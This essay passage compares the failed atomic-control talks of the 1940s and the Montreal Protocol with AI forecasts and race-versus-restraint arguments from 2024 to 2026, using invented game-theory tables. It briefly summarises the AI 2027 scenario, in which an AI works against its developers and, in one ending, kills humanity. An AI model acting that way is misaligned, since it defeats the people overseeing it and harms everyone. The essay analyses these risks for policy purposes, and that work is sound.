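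### When would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

American officials and scientists disagreed widely about how long their monopoly would last. In September 1944 Bush and James Conant, another senior science adviser, told the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave various estimates but from November 1945 usually said twenty years. Oppenheimer's group wrote that the position would change profoundly within "five to twenty years". Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, according to the defence publication War on the Rocks.

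Intelligence analysts came closer, but they still expected the first Soviet bomb too late. The National Security Archive reports that CIA estimates from 1948 and 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as a possible one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, almost a year before the earlier date.

| Who | When | Estimate | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Others could catch up within four years | By 1948 |
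| Franck's committee | June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the American head start | 1948–1949 |
| Groves | From November 1945 | Usually twenty years | About 1965 |
| CIA analysts | 1948–1949 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 possible | 1953 |
| Actual test | | | August 1949 |

Groves doubted that Soviet industry could support such a project. His other reason, which he kept to himself, was that the United States and its allies were secretly buying up uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that they controlled 97 percent of the world's output. Franck's group had already rejected the idea of relying on control of uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and very likely had large deposits of its own. American analysts later conceded, in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium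 reserves had been too low.

The worst forecast, Groves's prediction of a long American monopoly, had the most influence. Secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from arguing their case widely, and people assumed that Groves knew more than anyone else and so had the best estimate. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves. In a September 1945 survey, by contrast, about 90 percent of Americans thought the country could not keep the secret for long, although about 70 percent opposed sharing it.

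These estimates affected how much a failed negotiation seemed to matter. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a weaker one, because they thought the United States would then dominate atomic weapons for decades. If they had expected a Soviet bomb in 1949, they would have known their bargaining position was about to get much worse. That would have been a good reason to settle early, but also a good reason to build more bombs while the lead lasted, and Groves wanted the United States to have "the best, the biggest and the most" for as long as anyone had atomic weapons. A better estimate in Washington also would not have changed Stalin's programme.

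### Fear of the rival, and doubt about the danger

Nathan Sears's explanation for the failure was that the great powers feared each other more than they feared the weapon.

The order of events supports him. The American view of the Soviet Union changed between the autumn of 1945 and the summer of 1946, but nobody learned in that time that the bomb was less destructive than they had thought. In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had been seeking atomic secrets, and the diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow, which argued against cooperating with an expansionist Soviet government. Truman lost interest in international control within months. By the middle of 1947 even Oppenheimer had given up, and he asked the new American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

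Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that states will protect humanity only if they come to see doing so as part of their own national security. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan was meant to meet that condition by spreading atomic plants among countries, so that none would be helpless if international control collapsed. But until the plants were in place, the Soviet Union would have had to rely on American good faith.

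Sears's account works less well for officials who did not greatly fear the weapon, and so had no strong fear of it to compete with their fear of the Soviet Union. The US Army expected the bomb to be useful but not transformative in slowing a Soviet advance. Groves shocked a public hearing by saying that an atomic war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties. Many of the officials whom Zaidi and Dafoe call realists, meaning those who put national power first, did not think an arms race was especially dangerous.

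*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* makes this disagreement central to its explanation. Leading scientists and many politicians thought the bomb threatened humanity's survival, or at least called for extraordinary measures. Truman was only half convinced, and Stalin seems never to have entertained the idea. The article treats this as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people do not yet agree that it is dangerous. By the time they agree, institutions and habits have grown up around the technology and made it hard to control.

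The growth of nuclear arsenals shows how quickly this can happen. At the end of 1946 the United States had about seven atomic bombs, although military planners, who did not know the number, had drawn up a plan that required 196. By 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads, and alliances, military careers and theories of strategy depended on them. Giving up seven bombs would have been far easier, but governments could not agree even to that. The early period in Collingridge's dilemma may therefore be easy only compared with what comes later.

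The article's other argument explains why governments kept the weapons after almost everyone had accepted the danger. Many people believe that nuclear deterrence makes major wars rarer, although it would make the next one far worse. People alive today get most of the benefit, while later generations bear much of the risk. If deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, it has a 96 percent chance of lasting through a president's four-year term, but only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. Each president can reasonably expect to leave office before it fails, so the danger may never seem imminent, even though it is likely to arrive eventually. According to the article, climate engineering is likely to follow the same pattern, and AI may too.

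Yevgeny Uchaev and Artem Kvartalnov use the atomic talks of the 1940s as one of two cases in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, their 2024 article on how policymakers "eternalize" threats to humanity. Baruch's plan shows why eternalizing the bomb was attractive. An authority strong enough to remove the danger would have needed powers over mines, plants and punishment that no state had ever given up, while treating the bomb as something the world could live with forever required no such change. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) argue that eternalizing the bomb makes nuclear war more likely because it hides how severe the danger is.

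Britain's case partly tests whether the US-Soviet rivalry was enough to explain the failure of international control. Britain was an American ally and supported the Baruch Plan, yet it restarted its own bomb project after Hiroshima and tested a weapon in 1952. That fits the idea that states find it hard to rely on others for their survival, even allies. But Britain also feared the Soviet Union, so rivalry could explain its decision as well.

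### What one failure can prove

The atomic case shows that visible harm is not enough to bring about international control. It is weaker evidence about perceived imminence, because people had seen what one bomb did to Hiroshima, but the harm they most needed to prevent was a war fought with thousands of bombs. That war was still a forecast, and anyone who believed Groves could assume it was at least twenty years away. Many Americans also thought the bomb had ended the war with Japan, which made it look useful as well as dangerous.

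Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed its outcome. They also judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments distrusted each other, their interests conflicted around the world, and each expected something different from the talks. If any one of these was enough to make the negotiations fail, greater urgency might have made no difference in 1946 but might still make a large difference between governments that trusted each other more.

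AI is harder to control than atomic weapons were, because private companies build most AI, whereas governments owned the atomic programmes, and because advances in software are harder to detect than nuclear tests. But today's great powers know far more about each other than Truman's government knew about Stalin's.

The Soviet test of 1949 better shows what perceived imminence can do, because it turned a distant danger into a present one almost overnight. The American government responded urgently by developing the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon, and tested one in November 1952.

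## The ozone layer, 1974–1987, and a treaty on a projected harm

In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that scientists believed would slowly destroy the ozone layer. Scientists had shown that the layer was thinning only over Antarctica, and had not yet shown that CFCs were the cause. Governments accepted the limits largely because of a forecast, although they had failed to control atomic weapons even after the bombing of two cities.

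Ozone is a gas, and the thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and cataracts.

### A hypothesis and a ban on spray cans

CFCs do not catch fire or poison people, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, worked out that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then break down more ozone.

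Because CFCs drift upwards slowly, damage to the ozone layer would lag behind emissions. Molina and Rowland warned that any observed effect on ozone would probably get worse for some time afterwards. Some CFCs last for more than a century, so a government that waited for visible harm could easily have less warning than it needed to respond.

The hypothesis alarmed Americans because other researchers had already connected ozone loss with skin cancer. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) recounts a 1971 estimate that losing 1 percent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases a year. A senior executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative", but American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably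 be anticipated" to damage the stratosphere and endanger health. The next year the agency banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential sprays.

Sunstein thinks people acted on the forecast because they could easily picture skin cancer and lost little by giving up spray cans. Most European governments settled for voluntary codes. Their voters were less worried, and Britain in particular wanted to protect the exports of its chemical company ICI.

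American concern then faded for several years. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, recalls in his US Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, that the computer models gave different and sometimes contradictory predictions each time scientists refined them. In 1982 some American delegates to international talks said they would not have supported the aerosol ban if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. But world production of CFCs was rising again by several percent a year, and a National Academies Press volume gives this as a main reason for the renewed interest in controls. In 1983 the United States asked other countries to join it in banning CFC sprays, and the European Community refused.

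### From Vienna to Montreal

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and monitoring. Many people were disappointed that it contained no controls, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. But it set out how countries could add binding protocols later, and it let the UN's environment programme start negotiating one, as EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes.

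Two months later, British scientists reported that early-spring ozone over their Antarctic station at Halley Bay had fallen about 40 percent since the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed unbelievable. American and Japanese satellites had missed the "ozone hole" because engineers had programmed the satellites' computers to discard readings far below model predictions.

The models had also failed to predict a threshold. Chlorine over Antarctica had roughly tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion without visibly affecting ozone, but once it passed two parts per billion, the springtime ozone collapsed.

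Formal negotiations on a protocol began in December 1986. The United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95 percent, and the European Community wanted only to freeze them at current levels. They compromised on 50 percent, and the United States and about two dozen other countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, according to Colorado Public Radio's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn’t The Political Football* (2017).

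While the delegates were meeting, scientists were flying a converted spy plane over Antarctica to measure the chemistry of the hole. Two weeks after the signing, they announced finding high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal drop in ozone so far. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs and halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, had caused the hole. It also found that ozone had declined slightly but significantly over North America, Europe and much of Asia.

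### Did the ozone hole create the urgency?

Benedick argues that the negotiators acted on theory. Most scientists then thought the hole was an anomaly that might have a natural cause. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and the few measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed it declining. He calls the treaty "preventive action on a global scale" and says it was not a response to harmful events.

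Robert Reinstein, his deputy in Montreal, remembers the hole as "one of the big events affecting the negotiations". In an oral history published by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories, he says the Nordic countries and New Zealand were especially worried because ozone loss was greatest near the poles. James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner, whom Sunstein quotes, wrote that the discovery "dramatically transformed the politics of the international negotiations" and captured the public's imagination. The timing gives them some support, since the talks were stalemated through 1984 and produced a treaty within two and a half years of the discovery.

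Both accounts can be right, because a negotiator can leave the hole out of the scientific argument and still feel the pressure it creates. The hole probably had little effect on the size of the cut, since the models behind the treaty could not account for it. It may have helped persuade governments to negotiate, but a major scientific review and American industry's change of position came in the same two years, and nobody can separate the three effects with confidence.

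The hole did not persuade the most reluctant governments, which had a large industry to protect and could still argue about what had caused it. In 1987 France, Italy and Britain still wanted to "wait and learn", and Britain had stopped funding the Antarctic mission that discovered the hole, for what Benedick considers obvious political motives. The European Community changed its position only after scientists had confirmed the cause, and by 1990 it was asking for a timetable to eliminate CFCs.

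### Why the United States wanted a treaty

President Reagan's officials disagreed about controls. Opponents belittled the danger, and some argued that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. The Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) includes notes for a May 1987 meeting that called the costs of inaction "potentially enormous". According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), the president's economic advisers told him in June that they had started out sceptical, because environmentalists had too often cried wolf, but came to support a strong protocol after examining the data. Their cost-benefit analysis helped tip the debate, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024).

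Sunstein reproduces the EPA's own estimates. Most of the benefits come from avoided skin cancer deaths, and the dollar figures are for the United States alone.

| Policy | Benefits (1985 dollars) | Costs (1985 dollars) | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States acts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | 1.9% | 1.2% |

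By these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if no other country had acted. But acting alone would only have delayed the loss of ozone. By 2100 the ozone layer would have been almost as thin as with no controls, because other countries' emissions would have grown. It was therefore in the United States' own interest both to act and to get other countries to act too.

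These estimates depended on forecasts of cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165, and EPA did not finish its final *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) until almost a year after the signing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues in *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk* that the agency grossly overstated the benefits of its ozone rules. But the treaty would have been worth its cost even if EPA had overstated the figures in the table fiftyfold.

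The result also depended on how much weight the economists gave to distant deaths. Governments usually discount future benefits, counting them for less the further away they are. At 5 percent a year, a hundred deaths a century from now count for less than one death today. Reagan's officials used a relatively low rate, which Sunstein thinks may reflect some altruism towards later generations of Americans. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio, 2003) also finds that economic arguments played a significant role in the decision to lead the international effort. Such an analysis can justify acting on a danger that nobody considers imminent.

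### Companies, substitutes and trade

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so a policy change at one of them could matter a great deal. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, argues that a network of scientists and officials influenced the United States and DuPont, and that this changed the choices open to other governments and firms. In September 1986 an American coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls. Falkner (2005) considers such business support a key factor in the treaty's success.

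Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives to CFCs made it easier for governments to act. Some Europeans suspected at the time that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty to help sell them. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, disagrees. DuPont had found new propellants for spray cans in the 1970s, but it stopped looking for other substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when regulation looked likely. Many of the eventual substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so they were worth developing only if customers would have to buy them. DeSombre's dates suggest that the substitutes were more a result of the prospective treaty than a cause of it, although DuPont's earlier work on spray cans must have made the task look less hopeless.

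American companies also wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules. Much of the negotiation was about market share. The European Community exported about 40 percent of the CFCs it made and proposed limiting only production, which would have let it cut exports first without reducing its own supply. The United States wanted to limit consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports. Reinstein and a European colleague agreed over dinner to limit both, then asked a Swedish delegate to propose the compromise because their own instructions did not allow them to.

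To discourage countries from staying out, the treaty banned trade in CFCs with countries that did not join and provided for restrictions on products containing the chemicals. In Reinstein's example, a country outside the treaty could have kept making cheap refrigerators with CFCs and taken over the American market. So many countries joined that nobody had to impose the restrictions. Poorer countries, which had used few CFCs and saw ozone loss as a rich country's problem, got ten extra years to comply and later a fund to help pay for the change.

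### A treaty that governments could tighten

The 1987 agreement was too weak. After the panel reported in March 1988, scientists calculated that the Antarctic hole would be permanent if chlorine stayed at its existing level. Chlorine had to fall from three parts per billion to two, and a 50 percent cut in new CFCs would not achieve that.

But governments had designed the treaty to be changed. A two-thirds vote of the members could speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list, and the new dates bound every member, including those that had voted against them, six months after formal notice. Originally, that majority also had to account for at least half of the members' consumption. Adding a new chemical was slower because it took an amendment, which applied only to countries that ratified it. Panels of scientists and industry experts advised the members on what had become necessary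 and feasible.

In 1987 industrialized countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. In 1990 they agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and later moved the date up to 1996. DeSombre doubts that governments could have negotiated all of this in 1985 or 1987. Sceptical governments could join while the required cut was modest and the evidence uncertain, and they were already members when the evidence became strong. ADST cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition between 2050 and 2070.

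### How far the ozone case applies to AI

Governments could prepare an AI treaty in the same way while they still disagree about the danger. The Vienna Convention created a forum for negotiation before anyone outside a small group of scientists knew about the ozone hole. Governments could agree now on how to measure AI capabilities, which experts will assess them, and how to tighten a limit, even if the first limit is too loose to restrict anyone. They could then respond much faster to a convincing warning.

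Getting the United States or China to accept the voting rule would be much harder. CFCs gave no state a military advantage, so a country that lost a vote on them might lose money but not security. Even in Montreal, both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to protect their military use of halons, which put out fires in aircraft cockpits. AI matters more to military power than halons did, so the United States and China are unlikely to let other countries vote on how capable their AI systems may be.

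The United States could also act alone on CFCs without much risk. A country that limits AI by itself has to consider what its rival will do with the lead. DuPont could switch to selling a different product, but a similar switch would not much help a government whose rival already has a more powerful AI system.

Cheating was also less dangerous with CFCs than it could be with AI. When rich countries taxed and then banned CFCs, smuggling grew so much that at some American ports only narcotics exceeded CFCs in total value among smuggled goods. This threatened to delay the ozone layer's recovery, but it could not destroy the layer suddenly. If a single uncontrolled AI system could cause irreversible harm, an AI treaty could tolerate far less cheating.

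The harm from CFCs was also measurable, and most of it was gradual. The ozone hole was an exception, appearing suddenly after chlorine had risen for decades without visible effect. Even then, governments had eight years to correct their mistake, from the confirmation in March 1988 to the 1996 deadline. The basic chemistry of the stratosphere did not change in that time, whereas AI capabilities can change considerably in the six months that a Montreal adjustment takes to come into force.

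## Short AI forecasts, 2024–2026, used to argue for racing and for restraint

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays. He argued that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027 and that the United States had to build it before China did. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario with similar dates. In one of its two endings, a race with China leads to the death of everyone on earth. A government official who expected AGI by 2027 could therefore find both a detailed argument for speeding up and a detailed warning about doing so.

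### How each arrived at 2027

Aschenbrenner made his forecast by extending past trends. In his opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he compares OpenAI's model GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. Computing power for training had grown by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year, and better algorithms added about as much again. Together they produced a tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold over four years. He also counted "unhobbling", his term for removing limits that keep a capable model from being useful, for example by turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out tasks. Another four years at this pace would bring another jump of the same size by 2027.

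Aschenbrenner used "AGI" to mean AI that could do any remote job, according to the outside summary *Summary of Situational Awareness*. He expected vastly superhuman AI about a year after AGI, because AGI would take over AI research. His argument is weakest where he infers ability from computing power. A 10,000-fold increase in computing power is measurable, but the comparison with schoolchildren is only an impression, and the next increase might have improved ability less.

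*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) also extrapolated trends, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. A reader's summary on the newsletter Interconnects gives the main steps. Within a few years, AI companies may build a "superhuman coder" that can do all the engineering in AI research. Getting from there to an AI that can do all of AI research might take people about five years on their own, but they would have the superhuman coders to help them.

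AI 2027 describes a scenario in which superhuman coders make AI research four times as fast. At that speed, five years of ordinary progress would take 15 months. The scenario assumes that research then accelerates further, to 25 times the normal rate with a superhuman AI researcher and 2,000 times with superintelligence. The whole sequence takes place during 2027.

The 2027 in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely single year, but their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

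### A national project or a deal

In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no startup could handle superintelligence. He wanted AI companies to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, work with the military and intelligence agencies, and build the largest data centres in the United States rather than in dictatorships. *The Free World Must Prevail* allowed for a deal with China, but only once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would then share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence and rules on safety.

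"AI 2027", by Kokotajlo and colleagues, says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation", although its plot is hard to read as anything but a warning. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival when its researchers find signs that their newest AI is working against them. China wants an arms control treaty because it is losing, but American diplomats show no interest because the US is ahead. In one ending, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using the AI, which later kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and builds an AI it can control, and the same small committee ends up with power over the rest of humanity.

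In 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", which describes what it wants to happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions. Rodriguez and Cox describe the result as a cautious decade of safety work, with superintelligence arriving in 2040.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, responds to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. If China seems determined to race anyway, he thinks American companies should resume work as slowly as they can without losing. Racing is therefore his fallback, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan begins with a race and ends with an agreement.

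### Would a lead make anyone safer?

Gideon Futerman, of the University of Oxford, criticized Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" in 2024 using Nathan Sears's theory that fear of a rival tends to outweigh fear of a shared danger. He counted 31 mentions of national security in the essays and 6 of humanity, though word counts are weak evidence. His main objection was that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to foresee. A national AGI project would cost so much that officials would probably fund it only if they thought the country's survival was at stake, so convincing them of this would bring AGI closer.

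Futerman also doubted that a country would use its lead to be careful. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and during the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. He was more hopeful about negotiation, despite its failure in 1946, because neither country has superintelligence yet. The Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the United States had one, but an early AI agreement would not require anyone to hand over a finished weapon.

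Aschenbrenner's essays made a strong argument that a large lead would help safety. He thought safety mattered and expected the greatest danger to come from a close race. A two-month lead would leave the United States no room to pause, while a two-year lead would let it do six months of extra safety work at the critical moment, or divert much of its computing power to that work, and still be ahead.

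He also argued that a treaty would break down. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few more. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be fragile, because a country with a few hidden bombs could overwhelm everyone else. Aschenbrenner thought an AI treaty would be fragile in the same way, because if a lead of a few months is decisive, a country that secretly restarts its programme could win before the others respond.

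*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing while granting Aschenbrenner's central assumption, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved too quickly for rivals to catch up, and that speed would also make it hardest to control. Rivals who expected to lose their nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the data centres first. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to overthrow their own government.

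They think inspectors could catch a secret programme because the largest data centres are hard to hide from satellites. But they acknowledge this could change if companies learned to train such systems across many small sites or with much less computing power.

Much of the disagreement is about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. In a summary on his blog, For Our Posterity, Aschenbrenner calls controlling much smarter AI an unsolved but solvable problem, and he gives six months as an example of a useful delay. Lifland thinks making it safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. A two-year lead is very valuable if six months is enough, but if the work takes ten years, no plausible lead would be long enough and only an agreement could provide the time.

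### When racing pays

An invented example shows how the decision to race can depend on what leaders believe will happen to the winner. The United States and China each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, while the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 on average. The first table shows the results if the winner keeps control of its AI, with the American result first.

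| Winner is safe | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **US races** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

The United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if China holds back, and 5 instead of 0 if China races. The same is true for China. This makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the dominant choice for both countries but leaves each with 5, when each would get 6 if both held back.

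Now suppose both governments believe that any race has a 50 percent chance of ending in loss of control, in which case each country would lose 10 no matter who was ahead. A country that races alone has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 10, an average of 0. The country that holds back has an even chance of getting 0 or losing 10, an average of −5. If both race, each gets half of 5 minus half of 10, or −2.5.

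| Winner may lose control | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | −5, 0 |
| **US races** | 0, −5 | −2.5, −2.5 |

If China holds back, the United States now gets 6 by doing the same and 0 by racing, so neither country gains by breaking an agreement. But if China races, the United States still does better by racing. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because mutual restraint is stable but so is a race that neither side wants. In this example, restraint becomes stable once both governments put the chance of losing control above 20 percent, because the value of racing while the other country holds back then falls below 6.

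Each government must also think the other is likely enough to hold back. If the chance of losing control is 50 percent, a government should hold back if it sees at least a 29 percent chance that the other will too. If the chance of losing control is 30 percent, that threshold rises to 64 percent. Less reliable inspection can therefore be enough when both sides are more afraid of the technology. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion with other numbers. They assume that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0, so a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

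They also show why fear of extinction may not be enough without that trust. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of an AI they build. If they hold back, they see a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They will build theirs, even though they accept that it could kill everyone. If an agreement cut the chance of China building one to 5 percent, they would hold back.

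A shorter timeline changes these sums by leaving less time for safety work, which raises the chance of losing control. It can also make winning look more valuable, because a rival will have less time to catch up before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. The next table uses the same invented scale.

| What leaders believe | Chance of losing control | Value of winning | Value of racing alone | Value of mutual restraint |
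|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is far off | 10% | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| AGI is close, with less time for safety | 30% | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| AGI is close, and a lead is also worth more | 30% | 16 | 8.2 | 6 |

Leaders can accept both the forecast and the danger and still disagree about whether to race. Those who consider only safety work switch from racing to restraint when they learn that AGI is close, while those who also think a lead has become more valuable keep racing.

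The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If Washington puts the chance of losing control at 50 percent and Beijing puts it at 10 percent, Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington will then race too, because −2.5 is better than −5. A forecast that alarms only one government may therefore change very little.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times, first to later dates and then to earlier ones. It has also changed the milestones it forecasts. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading AI company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" can replace even the best human AI researchers.

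| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The April change came mainly from a measure called the time horizon, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his threshold for automated coding because one new model impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, but the forecast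 dates moved only slightly.

The November change was much larger, and it depended heavily on one report. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4 percent. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028.

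They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. METR put the speed-up at Anthropic anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the lower end would make 2027 look much less likely. Simple extrapolations in the same post give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these do not use METR's estimate, so the forecast would still have some support if that estimate turned out to be too high.

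Their advice changed less than their forecast dates did. They want AI companies to pause, or at least to practise "pacing", deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. They add that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the AI itself. Aschenbrenner had used the same fear of theft to argue for securing the laboratories and continuing to race.

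Other forecasters have moved their dates earlier too. "'I was seriously wrong'" (Nextgov/FCW, November 2026) reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, according to "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (Digg, November 2026).

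The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was more sceptical earlier in 2026, when he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", Patel (November 2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

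A danger can come to seem nearer even when the forecast date hardly changes, as the forecasts of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, show. *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes him in January 2025 as expecting AGI in three to five years, which meant early 2028 to early 2030. In October 2026, the Free Press Journal article "'It's Soon'" reported that he expected it within two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029, and that he was "updating nearer and nearer". The middle of his range had hardly moved. He had made a much larger revision in the few months before January 2025, from ten years to three to five.

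Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a much longer wait. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next" (Patel, November 2026), he gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but still saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A government that shared his view could reasonably expect to have over a decade, but would take a large risk by preparing only for that.

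### Who expected too little, and what a missed date proves

Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most but also underestimated progress. He had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September.

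This record is a reason to distrust the calmest forecasters, who were most likely to reassure a government. But revenue and test scores are easier to predict and check than loss of control.

Aschenbrenner's two main dates have not yet passed. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The outcomes will test his views on how fast AI improves and how governments behave.

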